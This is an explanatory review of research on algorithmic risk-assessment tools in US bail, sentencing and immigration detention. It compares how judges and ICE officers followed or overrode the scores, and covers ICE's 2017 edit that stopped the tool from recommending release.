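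Whether this makes the judges better depends on *w*. The data favor the judges if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offense. Below that, the data don't show which is better, and they don't favor the tool at any value between 0.01 and 100. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the judges do better at a *w* of 0.35 or higher when the outcome is new violent crime, which only 5 percent of people in the sample committed. If a new non-violent crime is considered far worse than an unnecessary cash bail, these results give no reason to prefer the judges.

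The tool did badly partly because of its cut-offs. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in 25 percent. That gap comes from the decision-making framework, which sets the cut-offs to reflect local policy. With more lenient cut-offs, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives.

The definition of a mistake also has a weakness. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and offends anyway. If only 5 percent of people respond to bail, most of these "correct" decisions prevent nothing. Imai and colleagues instead separate people whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent from those who would misbehave in any case and those who never would. This is closer to what a court needs to know, but it requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under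 both decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which showing judges the tool would help, and found them only among people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Showing it in only those cases would have cut the share of wrong decisions by one percentage point. They then gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and it was harsher than the judges in every group they examined. They told it to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't define this, so the model had to supply its own cut-off.

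### A city where most judges did worse than the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The study has since appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main findings. The city developed its tool using data on its own defendants and has updated it several times. The tool recommends detention for anyone with the top score of 6 for new criminal activity, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

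The judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. The report showed the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the tool does not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended.

The recommendation mattered, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detention. But judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases overall: 12 percent of low-risk cases, where it advised release, and 54 percent of high-risk cases, where it advised detention. These figures are based on which defendants were released, so a low-risk defendant who stayed in jail because he could not pay his bail counts as a harsh override, whatever the judge intended.

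A judge can override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than it does, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or commit a new offense. If only 11 would have done so had she released the 80 with the lowest scores, the tool ranked defendants better than she did. She released three more people who missed court or committed an offense and, because the total released is the same, jailed three more who would have done neither.

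The judge jailed some of the 80 people the tool would release, so the selective labels problem arises again. The researchers got around this by using the court's shift system, which matches judges with cases almost at random. Among defendants with scores up to a given level, some judges released nearly everyone and others far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. They repeated this at different score levels to match the release rates of different judges.

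By this method, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random.

The comparison with the tool is fairly solid. The standard error of the 2.4-point gap is only 0.5 points, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, because the 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points and the true share could be below half.

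It also rests on a surprising estimate that the misconduct rate among released defendants, which was 15.9 percent, would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. This would mean that the detained defendants, if released, would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent, lower than that of the people judges did release. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point drop. Even if the rate did fall, the number of incidents would rise, because more defendants would be free to commit misconduct.

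### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of judges beat the tool. This was probably more than luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half. The better judges were less likely than the others to have a background in law enforcement, but they did not differ clearly in experience, race, gender or political party. They also did not override the tool less often.

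Angelova and colleagues had to use a broader group than the top 10 percent for these comparisons because the estimates for individual judges were so noisy. They called a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90 percent. Some of these judges may well have done worse than the tool, although on average the group beat it by 1.5 percentage points.

High-skill and low-skill judges treated the tool's own inputs, such as age and criminal record, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

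Low-skill judges also overreacted after handling the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the accused person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while those of high-skill judges did not fall. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those still released did not fall noticeably.

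Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. This may help explain how a judge could do worse than chance, since money bail releases people who can pay, whether or not they are safe. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

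These conditions make a judge's skill harder to interpret. Angelova and colleagues treat a defendant's tendency to misbehave as fixed, so a good judge is one who picks the right people to release. But if supervision and treatment make people more likely to come to court, some of the high-skill judges may get their results from the conditions they set. A tool that only ranks defendants could not reproduce that effect, and low-skill judges might improve more by changing the conditions they set than by overriding the score less often.

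### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree about whether the tool alone would do better than the judges. The main finding from the Dane County trial, that judges decided about as well with the tool as without it, is compatible with the findings from the city. Angelova and colleagues had no cases without the tool, so they could not make that comparison. Even if a tool is better than the judges, they could gain nothing from it if they reject its advice in the wrong cases.

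Much of that conflict probably comes from the cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as Dane County had written it, including its preference for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues gave the tool the same release rate as each judge, which removed any such preference. A tool could rank defendants perfectly but recommend jail for the riskier half when only a tenth of them would misbehave. It would do badly on the first test, because it would jail so many people needlessly, but it would beat every judge on the second. Dane County's tool failed mainly through false positives, which an overly harsh cut-off produces. Comparing it with the judges at an equal rate of cash bail would show how much of the failure was due to the cut-off.

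The studies also differ less than they seem to in how they count errors. Angelova and colleagues measure only misconduct among released people, but at a fixed release rate this also reflects needless detention, because each additional release of someone who goes on to commit misconduct means jailing one more person who would not have. The judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, so a gap of 2.4 percentage points in the misconduct rate means roughly two more people released who commit misconduct and two more jailed needlessly. The method leaves out *w* because it does not test whether the judges should have released more people overall.

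The quality of the tools may account for some of the disagreement. The city's scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, whereas Dane County's scores seem to have separated high from low risk only weakly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review that found six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a tool ranks a random person who later commits misconduct above a random person who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Tools in this range leave a well-informed judge plenty of room to do better.

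Judges in Dane County may also have been better informed. They decided at a hearing with lawyers for both sides, while the city's judges usually decided from a report before anyone had spoken. Neither study tests whether this made a difference, but hearing from both sides would give a judge better reasons to overrule a score.

Finally, the judges themselves may have differed. Ben-Michael and colleagues report averages, which can't show whether a few good decision-makers offset several bad ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the tool in different ways, and examines how their behavior changes the estimated effect. A trial tests a tool with particular judges, and the same tool could have a different effect in another courthouse.

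### Which judges should be free to overrule the score?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse when debating these tools: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. They find mixed results on the second question. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. That figure is far below 90 percent, though it is a minimum and comes from a different test.

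On the third question, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most and see no evidence that judges rely on them too much. The second conclusion goes a little too far, because judges in Dane County moved toward the advice of a tool that may have deserved very little weight, which could be a sign of automation bias. Frequent overrides don't rule this out, since a judge who rejects good advice in one case can still accept bad advice in another.

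If the city's results are right, a court would want to let its best judges overrule the score and hold the others more closely to it. Angelova and colleagues say no single policy on human oversight will suit every setting, because the right one depends on how able the decision-makers are. But they also say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably, even with more than three years of data, so a chief judge would have trouble finding out which judges are good at overruling the score.

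## Virginia and Pennsylvania: sentencing judges who adapted or ignored the score

Sentencing judges, like judges who set bail, have to think about what a defendant will do next, but they also have to punish. A fair punishment depends partly on how much blame the person deserves, which a risk score does not measure. Risk tools have still spread to sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used them, and courts had done little to restrict them, even when a defendant challenged one in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Judges in Virginia used their state's tool selectively, and less over time. In Pennsylvania, most of the judges interviewed for one study never looked at theirs.

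### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also aimed to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and to choose them with a risk tool. The state's sentencing commission tried one version in six court circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

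The tool is a checklist that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions, and only if the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The original checklist gave points for the offense, criminal record, recent arrests, gender, age, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only 9.

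The commission set the cut-off to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of defendants, and raised it by three points in 2004. If a defendant scores below the cut-off, a probation officer or prosecutor ticks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, the alternative is probation or a shorter jail term. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another sentence without incarceration. The judge can find the score by turning the pages, but the form includes no estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

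Virginia's judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. A tick widens the range of sentences that count as within them, so a judge who ignores it and imposes the usual jail term does not have to explain why. In Kentucky, judges had to explain their decision when they rejected the recommendation.

### Reading the empty box

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were alike in age, record and recommended sentence, but only those below the cut-off were recommended for diversion. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Overall, judges followed the recommendation for diversion in 44 percent of cases. Prosecutors also contributed to these outcomes, because most felony convictions come from guilty pleas and the scores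 are available during plea bargaining.

The gap at the cut-off may exist because judges jailed fewer people when the box was ticked, or because they jailed more when it was empty. To separate these explanations, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002, using the same kind of subtraction as Albright, with offenders who were not eligible for the tool as the comparison group. In the roughly 65,000 cases covered by the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, incarceration among eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point and sentences lengthened by about 4 percent, but neither change is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

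If the tick helped people with low scores and the average stayed the same, the empty box must have hurt people with higher scores. The legislature wanted a tool that could only recommend leniency, but judges also treated an empty box as a recommendation against it.

By contrast, Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. In the 2019 working paper, people just above its first cut-off received sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. Yet after the tool arrived, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24 percent. Judges again seem to have read something into the empty box, this time that leniency was safe. Several told the researchers that a low score made them more comfortable about releasing someone, because they could point to it as a second opinion. This matches the blame theory from Kentucky, which fits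 better here than the idea that judges learned something reassuring, since the form gave only a ranking, not probabilities.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction in crime, although jailing high-risk people in place of low-risk people should reduce it even if the number of jail places stays the same. The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points. That rise could be chance, but the margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.3 points. They also found no sign that incarceration was canceling out a benefit by making people more likely to reoffend later.

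The result is weaker evidence against the tool than it sounds, because judges changed their decisions about whom to lock up in so few cases. Suppose that half of 100 eligible defendants score below the cut-off, and that the 6-point gap consists of 3 points less incarceration for them and 3 points more for the others. Then using the tool has kept 1.5 people out of jail and put 1.5 riskier people in. Among defendants who were not locked up, the reoffending rate was about 14 points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest-scoring tenth. Even with a difference that large, the swap would prevent only about 0.2 reconvictions per 100 defendants. Longer sentences for high-risk people would prevent some more, but the total effect could easily be too small to detect. The study is evidence against the large gains that simulations had predicted, at least for a tool that judges are free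 to ignore. It can't show what would happen if they followed it.

Judges followed the score less as the years passed. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, shrank the following year, and was mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the effect of the training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and did not find it useful. In 2009 the state made compliance with the guidelines part of judges' reappointment reviews, but this gave them no reason to follow the tool's recommendation, since a judge who rejected it still counted as complying.

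Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied the same judges in *Judging Risk*. They found that 46 percent of eligible offenders in 2016 had low scores and that 42 percent of those received an alternative sentence, though the rate varied extremely widely between judges. A strong majority of the judges they surveyed agreed that sentencing should consider the risk of reoffending. But a strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to incarceration, and alternative sentences were more common where treatment was available. Some of the refusals are therefore weak evidence of what judges thought of the score, since a judge may accept that a woman with a drug problem is low risk and still have no program to send her to. Other judges just disliked the tool, including one who said "I also don't go to psychics" and paid the worksheets very little attention.

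### Young defendants

Youth is among the best predictors of future crime, so almost every risk tool weights it heavily. But courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led, and so less to blame, and because they are likely to grow out of crime.

Virginia's judges mostly kept to the tradition of leniency toward young defendants. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 24 percent shorter than older defendants. In the working paper, they were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted, whether or not the box was ticked. This leniency is Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation for the tool's small effect, because judges who are reluctant to jail the young will not act on age, one of the most important factors in the score.

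The judges' leniency reduced the tool's effect but didn't eliminate it. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 still rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to the tool to see what the judges had prevented. The appendix has several versions of the simulation, because it isn't obvious what strict adherence means for a low-risk person who was facing prison.

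| Change in the chance of incarceration | What happened | Everyone with a low score avoids incarceration | Same, but those facing prison get 12 months in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | +1 point | −19 points | −7 points |
| Under 23, relative to older defendants | +4 points | +12 points | +8 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white defendants | no clear change | +3 points | 0 points |

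In the article's final version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) count less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence and longer sentences for the young as a drawback. The table shows that drawback relative to older defendants. Incarceration would have fallen for both groups, but by less than half as much for the young. Defendants under 23 made up about 27 percent of the eligible group, so an overall fall of 19 points and a 12-point gap between young and old imply a fall of roughly 10 points for the young and 22 for everyone else.

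These two versions leave the sentences of people above the cut-off as they were, including any leniency the judge showed. Two others replace those sentences with the average for people with the same score and guideline recommendation, so young defendants no longer get leniency for their age. Their sentences then rise by roughly 40 to 75 percent relative to those of older defendants.

The results for race are much less stable. White defendants were 11 points more likely to score below the cut-off than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, although the tool did not use race. The effect on sentences depends on what a low score leads to. If it turns a prison term into freedom, strictly following the tool lengthens Black defendants' sentences by about 18 percent relative to white defendants'. If it turns a prison term into a year in jail, the difference is small enough to be due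 to chance, and in one version the estimate favors Black defendants. The scores are identical in all of these simulations, so the racial gap depends more on the people who decide what each score should lead to than on those who calculate it.

Judges also treated defendants unequally when the decision was left to them. Black defendants received sentences about 15 percent longer than others with the same score and recommended sentence, or 12 percent longer when comparing people sentenced by the same judge. The working paper found no clear statewide change in racial disparities when the tool was introduced. But among the half of judges who responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores.

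### Mercy or error

A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may know that he is likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from a wider set of facts to check whether judges were departing from the original score because they knew more about risk. The second score did not predict who was diverted. But judges were more lenient toward women, unemployed people and the young, which looks more like sympathy than forecasting. Nobody recorded the judges' reasons case by case, so this is an inference.

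The aim is legitimate. Garrett and Monahan point out that retribution is arguably a proper concern at sentencing, though it has no place at bail, where nobody has been convicted yet. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also gives risk a limited role. Its 2017 revision tells sentencing commissions to develop tools that identify offenders of unusually low risk, according to *Assessing Risk*. Virginia's legislature asked for much the same thing because it wanted fewer low-risk people behind bars. It never instructed judges to be harsher to high-risk thieves and drug offenders, so a judge who was lenient with a young man whose box was empty was not defying that policy.

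A simulation that counts every lenient decision for a risky young person as a prediction error will therefore exaggerate how badly judges predict and how much a tool could improve on them. Stevenson and Doleac think this applies to bail too, since judges probably dislike jailing teenagers there as well. The argument is weaker for bail, because bail law does not make youth a reason to release a dangerous defendant.

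The judges' leniency toward young defendants doesn't explain why they refused diversion to more than half of the people with low scores, who were mostly older. It also doesn't justify the longer sentences they gave Black defendants, although some of that gap may reflect facts about the cases that aren't in the data.

It also isn't clear that judges knowingly weighed risk against blame. Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, argue that a judge can balance youth's higher risk against its lesser blame only if she knows how heavily age counts in the score. Otherwise she may take a high score as a sign of bad character and punish a young man more for being young. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, reports in *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) that only 29 percent of Virginia judges surveyed were "very familiar"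 with the tool. The sentences judges imposed suggest that some made allowances for youth anyway, but they might have made larger allowances if the form had listed the 13 points for age next to the box.

Poverty creates the same conflict, because judges may blame a poor defendant less for stealing but consider him more likely to steal again. Skeem and colleagues gave practicing judges invented cases that differed only in the defendant's social class and in whether they included risk information. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the risk information made incarceration less likely for relatively affluent defendants and more likely for relatively poor ones. A score may therefore change which aim of sentencing a judge has in mind, as well as what the judge believes about the defendant.

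### Pennsylvania: "Additional Information" or "NA"

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission introduced one, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, ten years later. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. The total runs from 0 to 18 and puts each person in a low, typical or high category. The judge sees neither the score nor the category. A small box on the guideline form reads "Additional Information" if the person is in the low or high category and "NA" if the person is in the typical one.

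"Additional Information" usually means a pre-sentence report, in which probation staff describe the person's background. The commission hoped judges would order these reports for unusual cases, read them, and find more people suitable for alternative sentences. The score could therefore affect a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report she would not have ordered otherwise, and learned something from it that changed her mind.

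For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

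Pruss's sample was small, since only 15 of the 86 judges approached agreed to talk. But those 15 were probably more interested in risk tools than the rest, which makes their indifference stronger evidence that other judges were indifferent too. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Many of the judges distrusted risk scores. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." Nine said without being asked that judges don't like being told what to do, though none of them thought this applied to themselves. Pruss nevertheless treats distrust as a secondary reason for ignoring the score. A slim majority of the judges supported using risk tools at some stage of a case, and many wanted more data when sentencing. Even a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment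 preferred the more detailed tool that the county's probation staff already used.

She gives three organizational reasons instead:

- **County habits.** Judges ordered reports in every trial case, only in serious ones, or almost never, and none of them wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.
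- **Changes to the instrument.** An earlier version showed judges the score and where it fell among other people's. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly negative, many of them warning of racial bias. It removed the most controversial parts one at a time until only the box was left.
- **Poor communication.** The pandemic derailed the planned training, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation was. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while she conducted the interview.

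Following the advice could also have harmed defendants. A report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would have been short anyway. One judge refused to keep people there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so." Probation officers had feared they would get far more requests for reports than they had money to handle, and were relieved when they didn't.

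The commission had to satisfy both a legislature that demanded a tool and a public that didn't want one. Its tool met the legal requirement but changed nothing. Critics who feared that the scores would make sentencing more racist can reasonably call this a success. Pruss, who discloses that she campaigns against such technology, sees the wasted effort as an argument for abolishing risk tools. But her interviews show only that judges will ignore a tool that doesn't show them its prediction and offers a report they don't want. Virginia's plainer recommendation did change sentences, at least for a while.

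Lawyers can also neglect a tool meant to help them. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences. Interviews pointed to settled work habits, doubts about the benefits, and ethical questions about how to design the algorithm. Some defenders also distrusted predictions that left out things they knew about the case, even though the predictions were still more accurate than their intuition.

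## US immigration detention: a tool changed so that it no longer advised release

Judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania could easily ignore a risk score because its designers were not their bosses. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, have less freedom to do so because their own agency controls the tool and a supervisor reviews each decision. In June 2017 ICE edited the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, and the share of people released fell by about half.

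### Two scores and a recommendation

ICE began using the tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, in two field offices in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. *Risk Classification Assessment in Immigration Detention* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) explains that the aim was to reduce detention by reserving it for people who were dangerous or likely to disappear. ICE did not publish the scoring rules, and Koulish and Evans obtained them only after years of requests and a lawsuit. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how the rules worked.

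The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, as it does for people with certain convictions. It then scores the person's danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and the risk of flight, mostly from answers in an interview. In the first version, 0 to 4 points meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high. A drunk-driving charge alone added 7 points, even without a conviction, which made someone a medium danger. On the flight scale, a spouse or child with US citizenship took off 2 points, and having no stable address added 2. Drunk driving also counted as substance abuse, so a single arrest could raise both scores.

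The two risk levels together produced one of four recommendations: release, detain but allow bond (the immigration equivalent of money bail), detain without bond, or leave the choice to a supervisor. An officer who disagreed had to give reasons, and a supervisor made the final decision in every case.

Staff detained people even when the tool did not recommend it. According to government figures, ICE detained 63 percent of people with a special vulnerability whom the law allowed it to release. Yet for the first two years, the tool recommended detention for such people only if they had come back after a final removal order.

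A detainee can ask an immigration judge for release, but many have no lawyer to help them ask. Judges had denied bond in about 54 percent of these hearings since 2001, and the median bond they set was $8,000. ICE's first decision therefore often stands. According to Evans and Koulish, neither the judge nor the detainee sees what the tool recommended. Evans and Koulish asked ICE's parent department for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights, and received none.

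### Five years of edits

Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the rules in documents that run to 2015, though most of the changes were small. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) examines one of the major changes, made in 2017.

| Date | What ICE changed |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Severity levels and points for criminal offenses |
| February 2015 | Severity levels and points again; date of entry replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors |
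| Around 2015 | The tool stopped recommending bond |
| June 5, 2017 | The tool stopped recommending release and referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors; flight-risk scores also changed |

Some early edits brought the tool's recommendations closer to what its users preferred. During the rollout, ICE told supervisors to override recommendations that conflicted with their office's existing policy. It later adjusted the scores and cut-offs to reduce overrides, and reclassified some characteristics from low to moderate danger. The tool originally referred people rated medium on both scales to a supervisor without a recommendation, but later versions recommended detaining them without bond. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019), a working paper based on 1.4 million cases, also concludes that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool. Officers may therefore have rarely overridden the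 tool because it had been changed to suit them, rather than because it influenced their decisions.

The February 2015 edit followed the Obama administration's decision to prioritize recent arrivals for enforcement. Evans and Koulish object that being an enforcement priority does not make someone a risk, and that the Constitution permits this kind of detention only to prevent flight or danger. Recent arrivals may have weaker ties and more reason to disappear, but without validation data nobody can tell whether date of entry predicts flight better than the factors it replaced.

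The Department of Homeland Security said it removed the release recommendation in 2017 to align ICE's processes with President Trump's order to end "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE maintained that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, Vice reported in *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. But bond recommendations appear to have stopped around 2015, according to ICE records that Hausman analyzed for a lawsuit.

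### How the 2017 edit affected releases

Hausman compared decisions made just before and just after June 5, 2017, a method called regression discontinuity in time. People arrested a few days apart are probably much alike, so a sudden change in how ICE treated them most likely came from the new software. Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. This estimate would also include the effect of anything else that changed at the same moment, such as an instruction from headquarters.

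The edit could have this effect even if staff became slightly more willing to override the tool. In an invented example of 100 people, the original tool recommends release for 12, refers 20 to a supervisor and recommends detention for 68. Staff release 5 of the 12, 5 of the 20 and none of the 68. After the edit, the tool refers 7 people and recommends detention for 93. Staff release 2 of the 7 and 3 of the 93, so releases fall from 10 to 5.

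Officers' actual overrides were just as lopsided. Before the edit, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. After the edit, they ordered release against its advice a little more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override advice to detain, and suggests that ICE officers may rarely do so because they lack independence. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study rejected such advice about half the time.

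Officers almost always agreed with the tool when it advised detention, but this is weak evidence that it influenced them, because ICE was already detaining about 90 percent of people. The sudden drop in releases after the edit is much better evidence. The size of that drop also limits how many extra detentions the edit can explain. Raising the detention rate from 90 to 95 percent would increase the number of people detained by only about 6 percent. Above the Law (2018), in *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool to Make Sure It Can Always Keep Immigrants Locked Up*, blamed the edit for a tripling of detentions in 2017, which would have required many more arrests.

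Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions and recommendations together, so Hausman can't separate their effects the way her Kentucky study did. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the 2017 version classed many people as high risk however long they had lived in the country. An officer might have detained someone because the screen showed a high flight risk, rather than because the tool didn't recommend release. The cut in referrals to supervisors is a third possible cause. Hausman acknowledges that he can't measure how much the scores mattered relative to the recommendations. His data also lack demographic information, so he can't tell whether the edit affected some nationalities or races more than others.

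### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020, lawyers from the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defense organization, sued ICE on behalf of two detainees in *Velesaca v. Decker*. The lawyers alleged that since mid-2017 ICE's New York office had followed an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone without bond, including people the tool rated low risk. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analyzed ICE's data for them. The first four rows of the table are his figures, as quoted by Judge Alvin Hellerstein in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), and the last row comes from a later ruling covered by Newsday.

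| New York office | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 5, 2017: everyone | 16% | 13% |
| January 2013 to June 5, 2017: low flight risk and low danger | 40% | 7% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019: everyone | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019: low flight risk and low danger | 3% | 1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025: cases under the settlement | 0.8% | 0.4% |

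This fall is far larger than the national one, although ICE offices across the country used the same tool, so the edit alone is unlikely to explain it. The complaint also treated the office's blanket policy as a separate change. Some of the fall came earlier. In 2013 and 2014 the office released around 40 percent of the people it arrested, with or without bond, compared with an average of 29 percent for the whole period before the edit.

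ICE denied the policy existed. It said that a supervisor made an individual decision in every case, and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in fiscal year 2019). Hellerstein replied that this could not explain such an abrupt fall, because ICE did not claim that the people it arrested had changed markedly around 2017. If anything, the record showed more arrests of people with no criminal background. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and in March 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017.

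His order seems to have had little effect. Months later, an ICE official testified that the office had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply with it, and the ACLU said officers were still using the 2017 version of the tool. The parties settled in March 2022, though ICE still disputed the allegations, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, train its officers, document their assessments and report to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022).

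The plaintiffs went back to court in March 2025, saying that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Nearly all of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice had continued after the administration that the plaintiffs blamed for it. Three years after the settlement, Hellerstein found that ICE was violating it. His order required a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day that ICE failed to comply (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

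### Can a software setting be a rule?

US agencies must usually give the public notice and a chance to comment before they adopt a binding rule. ICE changed a software setting without doing so. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that such a change may need to go through this rulemaking procedure, because it removes a lawful option from every case before an official opens it. His argument is stronger because the department said it made the edit to carry out a presidential order, not to predict risk better.

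Challenging the setting also has a practical advantage, because a court can examine whether ICE has adopted a general policy that stops officers from exercising discretion at all. Federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment in an individual detention case, so a detainee can't ask a federal judge to decide that an officer gave too little weight to his family ties.

ICE replied that its staff could still override the tool, and its lawyers told Hellerstein that decision-making authority remained "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". This reply has some legal support, because the Supreme Court said in 1993 that a duty to decide cases individually does not always rule out reasonable presumptions and generic rules. It also has some factual support, since ICE still released around 5 percent of people nationwide after the edit.

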